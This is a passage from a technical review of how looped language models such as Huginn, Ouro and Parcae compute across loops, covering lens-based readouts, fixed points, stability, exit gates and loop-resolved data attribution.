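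They read the hidden states with the logit lens and with a coda lens, which passes the state through the coda's two layers before the output layer. In ordinary language models, the logit lens often shows an early prediction that later layers gradually refine. In Huginn, the readings jumped up and down within every loop, and which layers were readable depended on the lens.

After the block's fourth and last layer, the coda lens almost always gave numbers, such as 6, 5 and 1, while the logit lens gave unrelated words, such as "unity" and "friendships". After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers, and the coda lens gave general words such as "answer". This is partly expected, because the coda receives only the fourth layer's output during training. Lu and colleagues add that this output must suit both the coda and the next loop, which may give it an unusual format. Whether the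 model appears to be doing arithmetic could therefore depend on which layer and lens are used.

The main test uses the most readable layer for each lens and tracks the ranks of two tokens from loop to loop. In $2 \times 3 + 1$, these are the intermediate result, 6, and the answer, 7. A token's rank is its place when all tokens are ordered by score, so the most likely token has rank 1. If the model worked step by step, 6 should approach rank 1 first, and 7 should follow some loops later.

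This didn't happen. On average, over 67 questions that the model answered correctly, both tokens rose quickly in the first few loops, and the answer was generally ahead of the intermediate result. In most examples, the two changed order around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but leave this for later work.

The rise of the 6 doesn't show that the model computed it, because all ten digits should rise towards the top of the list once the model expects a number. The control token, the word "the", can't rule this out, but an unrelated digit could. The test could also miss step-by-step reasoning. A loop contains four layers, and the models of Sesodia and colleagues sometimes took several steps in a single loop. If Huginn completes both operations within a loop or two, readings taken once per loop would show no delay even though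 it works in steps. Lu and colleagues accept that their tools may have missed a subtler or more distributed form of reasoning.

### Loops compared with written reasoning

Lu and colleagues also tested whether more loops could replace written reasoning on GSM8K. When they told Huginn to answer immediately, the number of loops made little difference:

| Loops, without written reasoning | GSM8K accuracy |
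|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 4.5% |
| 16 | 4.8% |
| 32 | 4.9% |
| 64 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 4.6% |

With written reasoning, the model reached 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking. Written reasoning uses much more computation, because the model runs all its loops again for every token it writes. With 32 loops per token, 100 tokens of reasoning take 3,200 loops. But scores didn't improve between 32 and 256 loops, which suggests that the amount of computation isn't the main limit.

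This also clarifies the results of Geiping and colleagues, who found a large gain from loops on GSM8K when the model wrote out its reasoning. The two findings are compatible if loops improve each written step but can't replace many written steps on their own. Extra loops also didn't help Huginn on the short programs of Jin and colleagues, which fits this explanation.

### Replies to the negative result

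Sesodia and colleagues did find intermediate steps in their small models, and they offer several possible reasons for the difference. One is that the lenses Lu used may miss what a trained probe would find, because neither lens learns where a particular quantity is stored. In the chain-following models, linear probes revealed the walk in far more runs than the logit lens did.

Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, describes a similar gap in a looped model with 30 million parameters, trained to follow chains of stored facts. The intermediate facts never became readable through the output layer. Yet as chains grew from one hop to ten, the loop at which the answer first reached rank 1 rose from the first to the fourth, so longer chains apparently took more loops of computation. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single-author preprint that compares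 two training runs with the same seed and trains no probes for the intermediate facts.

The other replies suggest that, because of how it was trained, Huginn may never have learned fixed steps. The models of Sesodia and colleagues could adapt their pace to a fixed number of loops. Huginn had to give a good answer sometimes after 15 loops and sometimes after 60, so it couldn't schedule a given step for a given loop. Its gradients also covered only the last eight loops.

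Random loop counts can't be the whole explanation, because one of the models that Liang and colleagues studied also trained with them but still moved along its chain from loop to loop. That model had trained only on chains of facts. Each step in a chain has a correct result, and training covers chains of many lengths. Ordinary text rarely has either feature, so training on it does less to make a model learn a regular step.

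The first reply implies that Lu's negative result may be wrong. The other two are attempts to explain the result, assuming it is correct. The arithmetic questions did have correct intermediate answers, so a lack of intermediate answers can't explain Lu's result. It can only explain why training on text might not have produced a step-by-step procedure.

### Newer tests of Huginn

A better lens is one way to test the first reply. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, estimate how a small change in the hidden state $h_v$ after one layer affects the state $h_t$ after a later one, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

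$$J_v = \mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right].$$

Multiplying $h_v$ by this matrix roughly converts it to the later layer's format, so the output layer can decode it. In Huginn, this worked across only about two loops, so Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens for the end of every loop.

On the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third of 16 loops onwards. Because Tokyo is the final answer, its early appearance doesn't show whether the model identified Japan first.

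A harder question asked which currency a boot-shaped country used before 2002. Huginn wrongly answered the euro, and Italy barely appeared in the readings at any layer. Ouro-2.6B, another looped language model, correctly answered the lira, and its readings for Italy grew stronger from loop to loop. An intervention that tested Huginn on two-hop questions succeeded in only 5 of 90 cases. These results suggest that Huginn is weak at questions that need an intermediate answer, and that Lu's choice of lens is not the only reason Lu found so little. They don't show how Huginn solves the questions it gets right, which were the ones in Lu's main test. A probe trained to read the intermediate result after every layer would be a more direct check for those questions.

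Wang and Reid also found that, with the plain logit lens, the top token matched the token Huginn produced next at 15% to 25% of positions, at almost every depth within the loops. In an untied model, the figure never exceeded 9% in the middle layers. They think random loop counts cause this, because any loop may be the last one in training and its state must then lead to a good prediction. This could also explain why Lu saw the final answer so early, since a model that may have to stop at any loop benefits from holding its best guess at the answer even while it is still computing an intermediate result.

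The two studies got different results for the fourth layer of the block. With the logit lens, it was the least readable layer on Lu's arithmetic questions but the most readable on Wang and Reid's general prompts. The studies used different prompts and measures, and the cause of the discrepancy isn't known.

The strongest interventions test how long the hidden state retains a result. Wang and Reid let Huginn run for several loops, then replaced the injected prompt with one that differed by a single word, without changing the hidden state. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement came at the twelfth of 16 loops. A replacement that late should have had little effect if the state stored a finished answer. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

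Removing the injected prompt altogether from the eighth loop on was just as damaging. The correct answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to around 40,000, which is no better than chance. This test is harder to interpret than the replacement test, because the model never ran without an injected prompt in training and might fail for that reason alone.

Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn continually recomputes its answer from the injected prompt and has a memory of only about two loops. The model is therefore unlikely to store an intermediate result early on and use it ten loops later, at least on the short factual prompts they tested. Their finding is still compatible with an iterative method, because gradient descent that received new data halfway through would also abandon its old solution and move towards the new one.

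## How looped language models settle and when they stop

Huginn's designers drew the number of loops at random in training, while Ouro, the looped language model that correctly named the lira, learns a rule for when to stop. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Ouro with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens each, nearly ten times as much text as Huginn's training used.

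Ouro runs all its layers, 24 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger, as one block four times, for an effective depth of 96 or 192. It has no prelude, coda or input injection. The developers began with eight loops but cut them to four after the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated. They then made the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's layers partway through training.

### Ouro's exit gate

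After each loop $t$, a small linear layer called the exit gate reads the hidden state and gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop $n$ is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_j),$$

and the model stops at the first loop where this reaches a threshold $q$ that the user sets, or at the fourth loop in any case. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the cumulative probabilities are 10%, 55% and 82%. A threshold of 0.5 then stops the model after two loops, and a threshold of 0.8 after three.

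The gate learns in two stages. In the first, it trains together with the language model. Every loop produces its own prediction of the next token, and the training loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\,\ell_t-\beta H(p),$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of loops, $p_t$ is the probability of stopping at exactly loop $t$, $\ell_t$ is the prediction loss there, and $H(p)$ is the entropy, which is largest when the gate spreads its probability evenly. Without the entropy term, the gate tends to collapse onto the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate favours them, which gives them more weight in training and improves them further.

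In the second stage, the developers freeze the language model and train only the gate. If the latest loop lowered the loss by $I$ (counted as zero if the loss rose), the gate's target probability of continuing is $\sigma(50(I-0.005))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 99%. No improvement gives 44%, so the target probability of stopping is never higher than about 56%.

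### Ouro's accuracy, safety and faithfulness

With four loops, Ouro-1.4B scored 82.4% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 59.6% for Qwen3-4B, an untied model with almost three times as many parameters. On MMLU, which depends more on stored knowledge, Ouro scored 67.4% and Qwen3-4B scored 73.2%. Looping saves memory but not computation, because four loops take about as much computation per token as an untied model of around five billion parameters. The two models were also trained on different data, and Ouro's last training phase included many worked solutions.

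Zhu and colleagues ran smaller experiments with matched data to find out what looping adds. Looped and untied models both stored about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so looping didn't help them memorise. Looping did help with nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23. On expressions with 24 operations, three layers looped four times scored 92.2%, compared with 34.8% for 12 untied layers. Six layers looped twice scored only 35.1%, so the advantage at equal depth depends on how many layers are looped and how many times.

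The next table shows how accuracy changes with the number of loops. The "Thinking" version has extra training on written reasoning, and OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Loops | MMLU, Ouro-1.4B | MMLU, Ouro-2.6B | OlympiadBench, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 74.6% | 76.4% |
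| 6 | 65.8% | 73.8% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 39.3% |

Running the model for more than the four loops used in training hurts performance slightly on multiple-choice questions and severely on long written solutions, perhaps because a wrong token early in a solution causes errors in the rest of it.

Zhu and colleagues claim that safety, unlike accuracy, keeps improving beyond four loops. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the responses. The share of responses with the worst rating fell as the number of loops increased, up to eight. At four loops, it was 0.9% (about three responses) for the smaller Thinking model and 0.3% (about one) for the larger. In Ouro-1.4B, the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts also moved further apart with more loops, which may make refusal easier. But the model's general accuracy declines over loops five to eight, and a less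 capable response can look less harmful to a judge.

Ouro's developers also claim that its loops are a faithful reasoning process, meaning that the steps are correct and that changing them would change the answer. They asked Ouro whether the questions in each of 1,000 pairs from the website Quora meant the same thing. The second and third loops agreed on 551 pairs, and the second and fourth on only 361. The developers conclude that later loops revise the answer and don't merely justify an early decision. By contrast, a linear probe could predict the final answer of Qwen3-4B-Thinking almost perfectly, which they take as a sign that its written reasoning hardly affects the answer.

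Disagreement between loops shows that the later ones matter. But with only two possible answers, 36% agreement is below the 50% that two coin tosses would produce, so the loops may simply lean towards different answers. The developers also acknowledge that they did not intervene on the hidden states, although their definition of faithfulness calls for it. They could do so with activation patching, which researchers have used on the chain-following models.

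### Cyclic fixed points

Ouro's answers to the Quora questions barely changed from the fourth loop on, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that they converge to a fixed point. But a model's answer can stay the same while its hidden state keeps changing. Blayney and Arroyo measured the hidden states directly in four looped language models: Ouro, Huginn, Parcae (designed for stability), and a "retrofitted" Llama (which other researchers made by adding a loop to the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B).

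| Model | Layers in prelude, block and coda | Training loops | Input injection | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | No |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

When a block has reached a fixed point, its output is the same after every loop, but the state still changes from layer to layer within the loop. For example, a block might have two layers, where the first adds 3 to a number and the second halves the result. Starting from 0, the number after the first layer is 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and it approaches 6. After the second layer it is 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and it approaches 3. Once the block has settled, every loop takes the number from 3 to 6 and back to 3. Blayney and Arroyo call this a cyclic fixed point.

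The same holds for any number of layers. Let $B_1,\dots,B_k$ be the layers and $X^*$ a state that the whole block leaves unchanged:

$$B_k(\cdots B_2(B_1(X^*))\cdots)=X^* .$$

Applying $B_1$ to both sides and writing $Y^*=B_1(X^*)$ gives

$$B_1(B_k(\cdots B_2(Y^*)\cdots))=Y^* .$$

So $Y^*$ is a fixed point of the same cycle started at the second layer. Repeating the argument gives each layer its own fixed point, and these points can be far apart.

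The attention patterns must then settle too. In a given layer, the query and key weights are the same in every loop, so the pattern can change only if the layer's input changes. Blayney and Arroyo turn this into a bound. If $X_t$ is the layer's input at loop $t$ and $\alpha_t$ its attention pattern, then

$$\|\alpha_t-\alpha_{t-1}\|\le \frac{B\kappa}{\sqrt d}\,\|X_t-X_{t-1}\| ,$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the size of the input, $\kappa$ is the size of the combined query and key weights, and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The constant in front may be large, so patterns can still shift noticeably while the state is moving. As the changes in the state shrink to zero, the changes in attention must do so as well.

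To test for convergence, researchers ran the models on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state after 128 loops. In Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae, the distance fell quickly. Ouro's state kept drifting, though by less with each loop. Even Ouro's attention patterns looked much the same in each of the first eight loops, but they changed in later ones. Once a model settles, its late loops look alike whatever the earlier ones computed, which limits what researchers can learn from them.

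The orbits that Geiping and colleagues saw in Huginn are rare. Blayney and Arroyo classified the path of every token in the test set and found that about 0.02% did not reach a fixed point. With the long system prompt used for the original orbit plots, the figure rose to 0.14%. They chose the classification thresholds by eye, so the exact figures are uncertain, but such paths were also rare under other thresholds.

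### The stages within each loop

An untied transformer tends to go through stages. Early layers often mix information between positions, middle layers form states that summarize the text well, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and Arroyo asked whether a looped model goes through these stages once across all its loops or repeats them in every loop.

They gave each layer a mixing score, which is 0 if every position attends to a single token and 1 if attention is spread evenly over all the available tokens. They then measured how closely the score's rise and fall over one loop, including any prelude and coda, matched the pattern across the layers of a comparable untied model. The correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro, so each loop in these models repeats, to varying degrees, the stages an untied model goes through once.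 In Huginn the correlation was −0.24. Very large values in the hidden state seem to drive these stages in other models, and Huginn's frequent normalisation prevents such values.

The retrofitted Llama inherited its layers from an untied model, so its high correlation is unsurprising. Parcae is better evidence because it was trained with loops from the start. Small models that always ran four loops, with a loss only on the last, also developed repeating stages, so the pattern doesn't depend on rewarding predictions from early loops.

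Repeating the stages has a drawback in Ouro. The model has no coda, so the last layers of its block must prepare the next-token prediction in every loop. The first layers of the next loop then partly undo this preparation. Under the logit lens, accuracy falls near the start of each later loop and recovers towards its end.

The mixing score measures only how widely attention spreads, so two loops with identical scores could retrieve different links of a chain. Repeated stages are therefore compatible both with an algorithm that advances at every loop and with one that only refines the same answer.

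### Spectral radius and stability

Why do some loops settle while others drift or explode? Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, separate the part of the loop that simply carries the old state forward from the rest:

$$h_{t+1}=Ah_t+Be+R(h_t,e).$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, $e$ is the injected prompt, $A$ and $B$ are matrices, and $R$ contains the attention and MLP computations. Dropping $R$ leaves a linear approximation that is easy to analyse. If two runs on the same prompt start from different states, the term $Be$ cancels and the difference $\delta_t$ between them follows

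$$\delta_{t+1}=A\delta_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_t=A^t\delta_0 .$$

The state's long-run behavior depends on the spectral radius of $A$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If it is below 1, every difference eventually shrinks toward zero, and the state approaches a fixed point set by the prompt. In one dimension with $A=0.5$, the rate in the two-layer example above, five loops leave $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of the initial difference. With $A=0.9$, 59% remains after five loops. With $A=1$, the difference never shrinks, and with $A=1.1$ it grows by 61% over five loops.

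The simple percentages hold only when $A$ acts on each direction separately. The matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

also has a spectral radius of 0.5, but a difference of length 1 in the second coordinate first grows to about 2.1 and is still 0.63 after five loops. A spectral radius below 1 guarantees that differences vanish in the end, not that they shrink at every loop.

Prairie and colleagues trained looped models with unconstrained $A$ at several learning rates. The runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, and the successful runs stayed below 1. In Parcae, $A$ is diagonal and each entry has the form $e^{-c}$ with $c$ positive, so the spectral radius always lies between 0 and 1. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while the unconstrained model trained successfully only at the lowest.

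Blayney and Arroyo measured the spectral radius of $A$ in trained models. It was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models, so training had not pushed any of them towards instability. It was 0.24 in Huginn, but the approximation does not apply there because Huginn, like Ouro, normalises the running hidden state, so the next state is no longer $Ah_t$ plus separate terms. Huginn does settle, but we can't use the 0.24 to explain why or predict how fast.

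They also changed the spectral radius directly by replacing $A$ with a single fixed number in small Parcae models trained with at most 16 loops. With the number set to 0.25, the mixing stages stayed nearly the same up to 128 loops. With it set to 1, the hidden state kept growing, the stages drifted, and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops. Since little else differed between the models, this is good evidence that stability helps a model work at loop counts not used in training.

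$R$ can matter even where the formula applies. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) examined the Jacobian of the whole loop, including $R$, in a very small variant of Parcae. The Jacobian's spectral radius was below 1 at the fixed points, but small disturbances could still grow for one loop, and some starting states did not settle within the available loops. The models also learned a multi-hop copying task when $A$ was zero, provided the number of loops was fixed. Information can therefore pass from loop to loop through $R$ alone, so a small $A$ doesn't mean a short memory.

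### Input injection and normalisation

In the linear approximation, input injection keeps the prompt from fading as $A$ shrinks the old state. Combining the prompt and state through a learned matrix, as Huginn and the retrofitted models do, also allows $A$ to shrink the state. Without injection, an ordinary residual connection carries the state over unchanged, so $A$ is the identity and its spectral radius is exactly 1. Simply adding the prompt to the state doesn't change $A$.

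Blayney and Arroyo checked this in models with random weights. No arrangement of normalisation was stable without input injection. Most were stable with it, but the arrangement used in Ouro was not. Ouro's drift may therefore come from its normalisation as well as from the missing injection.

*Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* reports that removing the normalisation between Ouro-2.6B's loops made the model fail on a balanced yes-or-no task. With four loops, its score fell from 64% to 0% because the output layer stopped producing either of the two possible answers. The hidden state did not explode, and its length never exceeded about twice its value after one loop.

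Yet normalisation between loops isn't necessary in general. Small models trained without it from the start did at least as well as models with it, and better at loop counts other than the trained one. Ouro's later layers and output layer seem to depend on the kind of state they received in training. The released model's accuracy fell only to 58% at 32 loops, so a drifting state can keep much of its usefulness over many loops.

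### Exit gates and simple stopping rules

Stopping once the hidden state hardly changes can work in Ouro despite the drift, because the change per loop still shrinks. Zhu and colleagues compared this rule on MMLU with the exit gate after both stages of training. At an average of two to three loops, the rule's accuracy was within one or two percentage points of the gate's.

In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) argue that a gate trained together with its model determines both when the model stops and how much each loop's prediction counts in the training loss. A poor result could therefore come from stopping at the wrong loop or from the hidden states that this weighting produces.

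To separate these causes, they trained small models on arithmetic modulo 23, with up to ten operations per expression and at most six loops. Some models learned a gate. Others had no gate and were trained with fixed weights on the six losses, with the most weight on the first loop. The models without a gate stopped when the gap between the two highest logits, a simple measure of confidence, passed a threshold. The table shows the average number of loops each kind of model needed to reach a given accuracy when the gate's training also favoured early loops.

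| Training and stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, confidence rule | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Larger gate with two layers | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |

Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on the models trained with fixed loss weights, so a gate can represent a good stopping rule. They did no better than the old gates on the models that had been trained with a gate. The problem was therefore mainly in the hidden states that joint training had produced.

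*Parcae* reports a similar problem with early loops. A stopping rule can save computation only if the early states already support a good prediction, but a small model with a constrained $A$ had a validation loss of 8.99 with one loop, compared with 2.97 with eight. When Prairie and colleagues sampled a separate number of loops for each text in a batch, the one-loop loss fell to 3.38, while the eight-loop loss hardly changed.

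The evidence against learned gates is weaker in Ouro itself. Popescu and colleagues tested both sizes of Ouro on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used separate data to choose the best of several simple rules, then compared it with the gate. The gate was more accurate in six of the twelve comparisons, the simple rule in five, and they tied in one. Most differences were small and came from single runs. Ouro's second training stage, which leaves the language model unchanged, may help its gate, although a similar objective worked less well in the arithmetic models.

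Stopping early saves time, but when the looped block is small, the speedup is smaller than the reduction in loops. In an arithmetic model, cutting the average number of loops from 6 to 1.26 made the model only 1.36 times as fast. In Ouro-1.4B, whose block contains nearly all the computation, the gate made the model 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast.

### Whether depth follows difficulty

In the arithmetic experiments, the number of loops ranked expressions by difficulty. The model stayed uncertain for more loops on expressions with more operations, and its hidden states took longer to settle. This was still true of expressions longer than any in training. The learned gates also assigned later exits to harder expressions, even though the models' accuracy was poor. But the best models needed only about 1.5 loops on average for expressions with up to ten operations, so one loop must often cover several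 operations.

The evidence from Ouro is less direct. With the fully trained gate and an average of 2.5 loops, Ouro scored about 66% on MMLU. Based on the Ouro-1.4B results in the table above, giving two loops to a random half of the questions and three to the other half would score about 63.6%, so the gate must be giving extra loops to questions that benefit from them. With a gate that had completed only the first stage of training, the model scored about 64%, hardly better than the random split.

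In Popescu and colleagues' tests, Ouro-2.6B used an average of 3.68 loops on ARC-Easy and 3.38 on the harder ARC-Challenge. They chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, and the prompts contained different numbers of examples, so comparing the averages can't show which questions the gate treats as hard.

A gate that learns from improvements in the loss also isn't trained to recognise difficulty. If a question is so hard that another loop brings no progress, the gate's training target is the same as for a question the model has already solved, and it should stop early on both. To test whether the number of loops Ouro uses depends on the work a prompt requires, researchers would have to vary the number of steps a problem requires within one task, keep the threshold fixed, and look separately at the questions the model gets right.

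## Are loops harder to interpret than induction circuits?

Researchers understand the induction circuit better than they understand any trained loop, but looping accounts for only part of the difference. An induction head performs a single lookup, while a model that follows eight links or combines 32 shuffles needs many intermediate results, whether or not it loops.

The table puts the same five questions to the induction circuit and to the seven cases.

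| Case | Tied to particular heads or weights? | Intermediate states nameable? | Interventions change answers as predicted? | Holds at other loop budgets? | Holds on natural text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit | Yes in small models, by behaviour in large ones | Yes, the preceding token | Yes | Does not apply | Partly |
| Regression, linear attention | Yes, the design fixes their form | Yes, the residuals | No test | Yes, within limits | No test |
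| Regression, GPT-2-style loop | No | Partly, with probes | No test | Stays at a fixed point | No test |
| Chains of links | No | In most runs | Within one chain, but rarely across chains | Pace depends on the training budget | Usually not |
| Running products | No | Yes, at every position | Yes | Speed depends on the training budget | No test |
| Induction heads in looped language models | Heads, by behaviour | No test | Removing heads does harm | Two loops only | Yes |
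| Huginn | No | Rarely | Rarely, on two-hop questions | Gains level off near 32 loops | No known procedure to test |
| Ouro and models that settle | Stages, by attention pattern | Stages, but not results | For stability, but not for answers | Only if the state settles | Yes |

The induction circuit's clearest advantage over loops is in the first column. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the network carries activations from a corrupted input. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the previous-token head and the induction head together are sufficient for induction. The experiments on chains and running products locate the computation by loop and by position in the text, but they don't reduce it to a set of heads. The linear-attention loop has known weights, but its designers fixed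 their form before training.

Induction circuits are easier to interpret than loops, but by a smaller margin on natural text. Induction heads are the best understood mechanism of in-context learning partly because they do so little. They explain only part of few-shot learning, since removing function-vector heads reduces few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads does. Barez and colleagues say that a discovered circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

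### Long tasks with and without loops

Two comparisons help separate the effect of loops from the effect of long tasks. The first keeps the task short and adds a loop. In the looped language model of Kapl and colleagues, induction heads showed up on the usual prefix-matching score in both loops, about as strongly as in the untied model, so looping didn't hide the one-step mechanism.

The second comparison uses long tasks but removes the loop. On chains of links, probes could read the intermediate nodes in order from the looped model, but in an untied model of equal depth most of the nodes became readable together, in the late layers. On lists of shuffles, Li and colleagues found signs of a parallel scan in untied models but could not prove that the models ran one. Long procedures are therefore hard to identify in ordinary transformers too, and on the chain task the untied model was harder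 to interpret than the looped one, at least at the one position probed.

The untied model also formed a staircase when trained with an extra loss on its intermediate layers. Loops are therefore one way to get readable intermediate states, but a researcher who can change the training may be able to get them without loops.

### One set of weights for every loop

A looped model has fewer weights to explain. With 32 loops, Huginn's block applies 128 layers but has only four layers of weights. If every loop repeats the same stage, an account of one loop may also cover the others. Blayney and Arroyo measured attention patterns in four models and found that they repeat to some degree in three.

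The weights alone don't determine what a head does in a looped model, because its input changes from loop to loop. One head in a two-loop model, for example, attended to the first token of the prompt in the first loop and to the answers in the examples in the second. Removing such a head removes it from both loops, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which loop the head mattered in. Researchers can instead replace its output in one loop at a time. Sharing weights leaves them fewer weights to examine, but they then have as many head applications to test as in an untied model of the same effective depth.

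The schedule is a more serious problem because it can differ between models. "The third loop finds the third node" may hold for a model trained with one loop per hop but not for one trained on the same task with half as many loops. The order of steps in an induction circuit is more constrained, because the shift by one token has to come before the match. For running products, the rule that relates speed to the training budget is what carries over between models, and studying a single model would not have revealed it.

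Two models with the same schedule can differ internally. Lam-Muir trained a new copy of the chain-following model of Kohli and colleagues with the same configuration and random seed, but small numerical differences made the two training runs diverge. The typical loop at which the answer first appeared was identical in both models for every chain length, but how far the hidden state moved per loop failed the agreement test that Lam-Muir had set in advance. Barez and colleagues list stability across training runs among their five criteria for a good explanation. By that standard, the timing of the answer is a better finding than the movement of the hidden state.

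### When the hidden state grows

In a looped model the hidden state has two uses, since the output layer turns it into a prediction and the next loop takes it as input. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, argue that a loss on the prediction controls only what affects the prediction, and that the state's length usually doesn't. Most output layers first rescale the state to a standard length. Doubling the state $H$ then leaves the loss $\mathcal L$ unchanged, so

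$$\nabla_H \mathcal L \cdot H = 0 ,$$

and the loss gives no direct signal to make the state longer or shorter.

The next loop does inherit the length, if nothing rescales the state on the way. Write the state as $H = su$, where $u$ is its direction at a standard length and $s$ is its scale. The layers normalise their inputs, so what the block adds, $b(u)$, depends only on the direction when $s$ is large. Split $b(u)$ into a part $a(u)\,u$ along the state and a part $b_\perp(u)$ at right angles to it. To a good approximation, one loop then does this:

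$$s \;\to\; s + a(u), \qquad u \;\to\; u + \frac{b_\perp(u)}{s} .$$

If $a(u)$ stays positive, the state gets longer with every loop and its direction changes less and less. A sideways step of size 1 turns the direction by about 0.1 radians when $s$ is 10, and by about 0.0001 radians when $s$ is 10,000.

Sharma and Vu trained looped models with 44 million and 129 million parameters on Wikipedia text. The models ran four loops, with no normalisation between loops and a loss applied after each one. The next table gives results for the larger size. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

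| Output layer | Final length of the state | Perplexity, one loop | Perplexity, four loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | 56,051 | 4.98 | 4.97 |
| Not normalised | 77 | 4.68 | 4.55 |
| Normalised, with a penalty on length | 22 | 4.67 | 4.53 |

Adding a loss at every loop did not stop the states from growing longer, but a simple penalty on their length did. The model with the longest states gained almost nothing from its last three loops, as expected from the formula for the direction.

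These results concern training, and Sharma and Vu did not test any interpretability tools, but the results have a consequence for such tools. The logit lens normally includes the final normalisation, so it ignores a state's length, whereas the raw distance between two states depends on it. In a model of this kind, the lens may show no change while the distance suggests a large one. The growth in length itself seems to matter little, since the average loss rose by at most 0.0055 when Sharma and Vu reset every state to its length after the first loop.

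Multiplying the final state of Ouro-1.4B, a larger released model, by factors from 0.1 to 10 left its loss essentially unchanged. This confirms that the output layer is insensitive to the state's length in a model of that size, but it doesn't show that Ouro's states grow, because Ouro normalises them between loops.

Lam-Muir had to withdraw a conclusion for this reason. In the copied chain-following model, the hidden state seemed to slow down just as the answer appeared, as if the computation were converging. Controls run before publication showed that the slowdown disappeared once the state's length was factored out. After the answer had appeared, about 96% of the squared movement per loop lay along the state's existing direction. This movement changed the logits by less than 0.00001 in nine cases out of ten, compared with 0.18 for the perpendicular movement. Any convergence test that uses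 raw distances risks the same mistake in a model without normalisation between loops.

### How suddenly an answer forms

Lam-Muir's main result is that the gap between the two highest logits changed by a median of 5.8 to 8.0, depending on the length of the chain, in the single loop where the correct answer first became the top prediction. Some change is guaranteed because the answer has to overtake its rivals, so Lam-Muir compared these loops with 71 steps in which the correct answer came equally close to the top without reaching it. In 96% of the 274 loops where the answer reached the top, its margin changed by more than it did in 90% of the comparison steps.

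The jump shows only when the answer can be decoded from the output layer. The model may have computed it gradually over earlier loops rather than in a single one. The intermediate facts never appeared in that layer's output either, though Massoli and colleagues' probes found them in models of the same design. Lam-Muir's follow-up measurement is consistent with this caution. The state's direction turned sharply in the loop where the answer appeared, but after the final normalisation the turn was 1.46 times the earlier movement, just short of the 1.5 threshold set in advance.

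This is much less of a problem for an induction head, because its result is a token in the prompt, which an output layer can decode. A loop's intermediate result may be a position in a chain, a partial sum or something without a name, and there is no reason to expect an output layer trained on final answers to turn it into a word.

### Tracing a training example to a loop

Another way to study a mechanism is to find the training examples that produced it. An existing method, TracIn, scores the influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z'$ by comparing their gradients, which describe how training on each example would change the weights. A positive score means that training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$. In a looped model, the score adds up the effects from all the loops, so opposing effects can cancel. If an example helps by 5 units in loop 2 and hurts by 4 in loop 7, its score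 is only 1.

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, split the score by loop, in a method they call Step-Decomposed Influence. The gradient for the shared weights is already a sum of one term per loop. Write $\phi_{k,t}(z')$ for the term from loop $t$ at saved checkpoint $k$, $g_k(z)$ for the training example's whole gradient and $\eta_k$ for the learning rate. The influence at loop $t$ is

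$$I_t(z,z') = \sum_k \eta_k\; g_k(z)\cdot \phi_{k,t}(z') ,$$

and these values add up exactly to the original score for the looped block. The gradients are too large to store for every example and loop, so the method compresses them during the backward pass. In a model with 135 million parameters, the compression introduced an error of about 4%.

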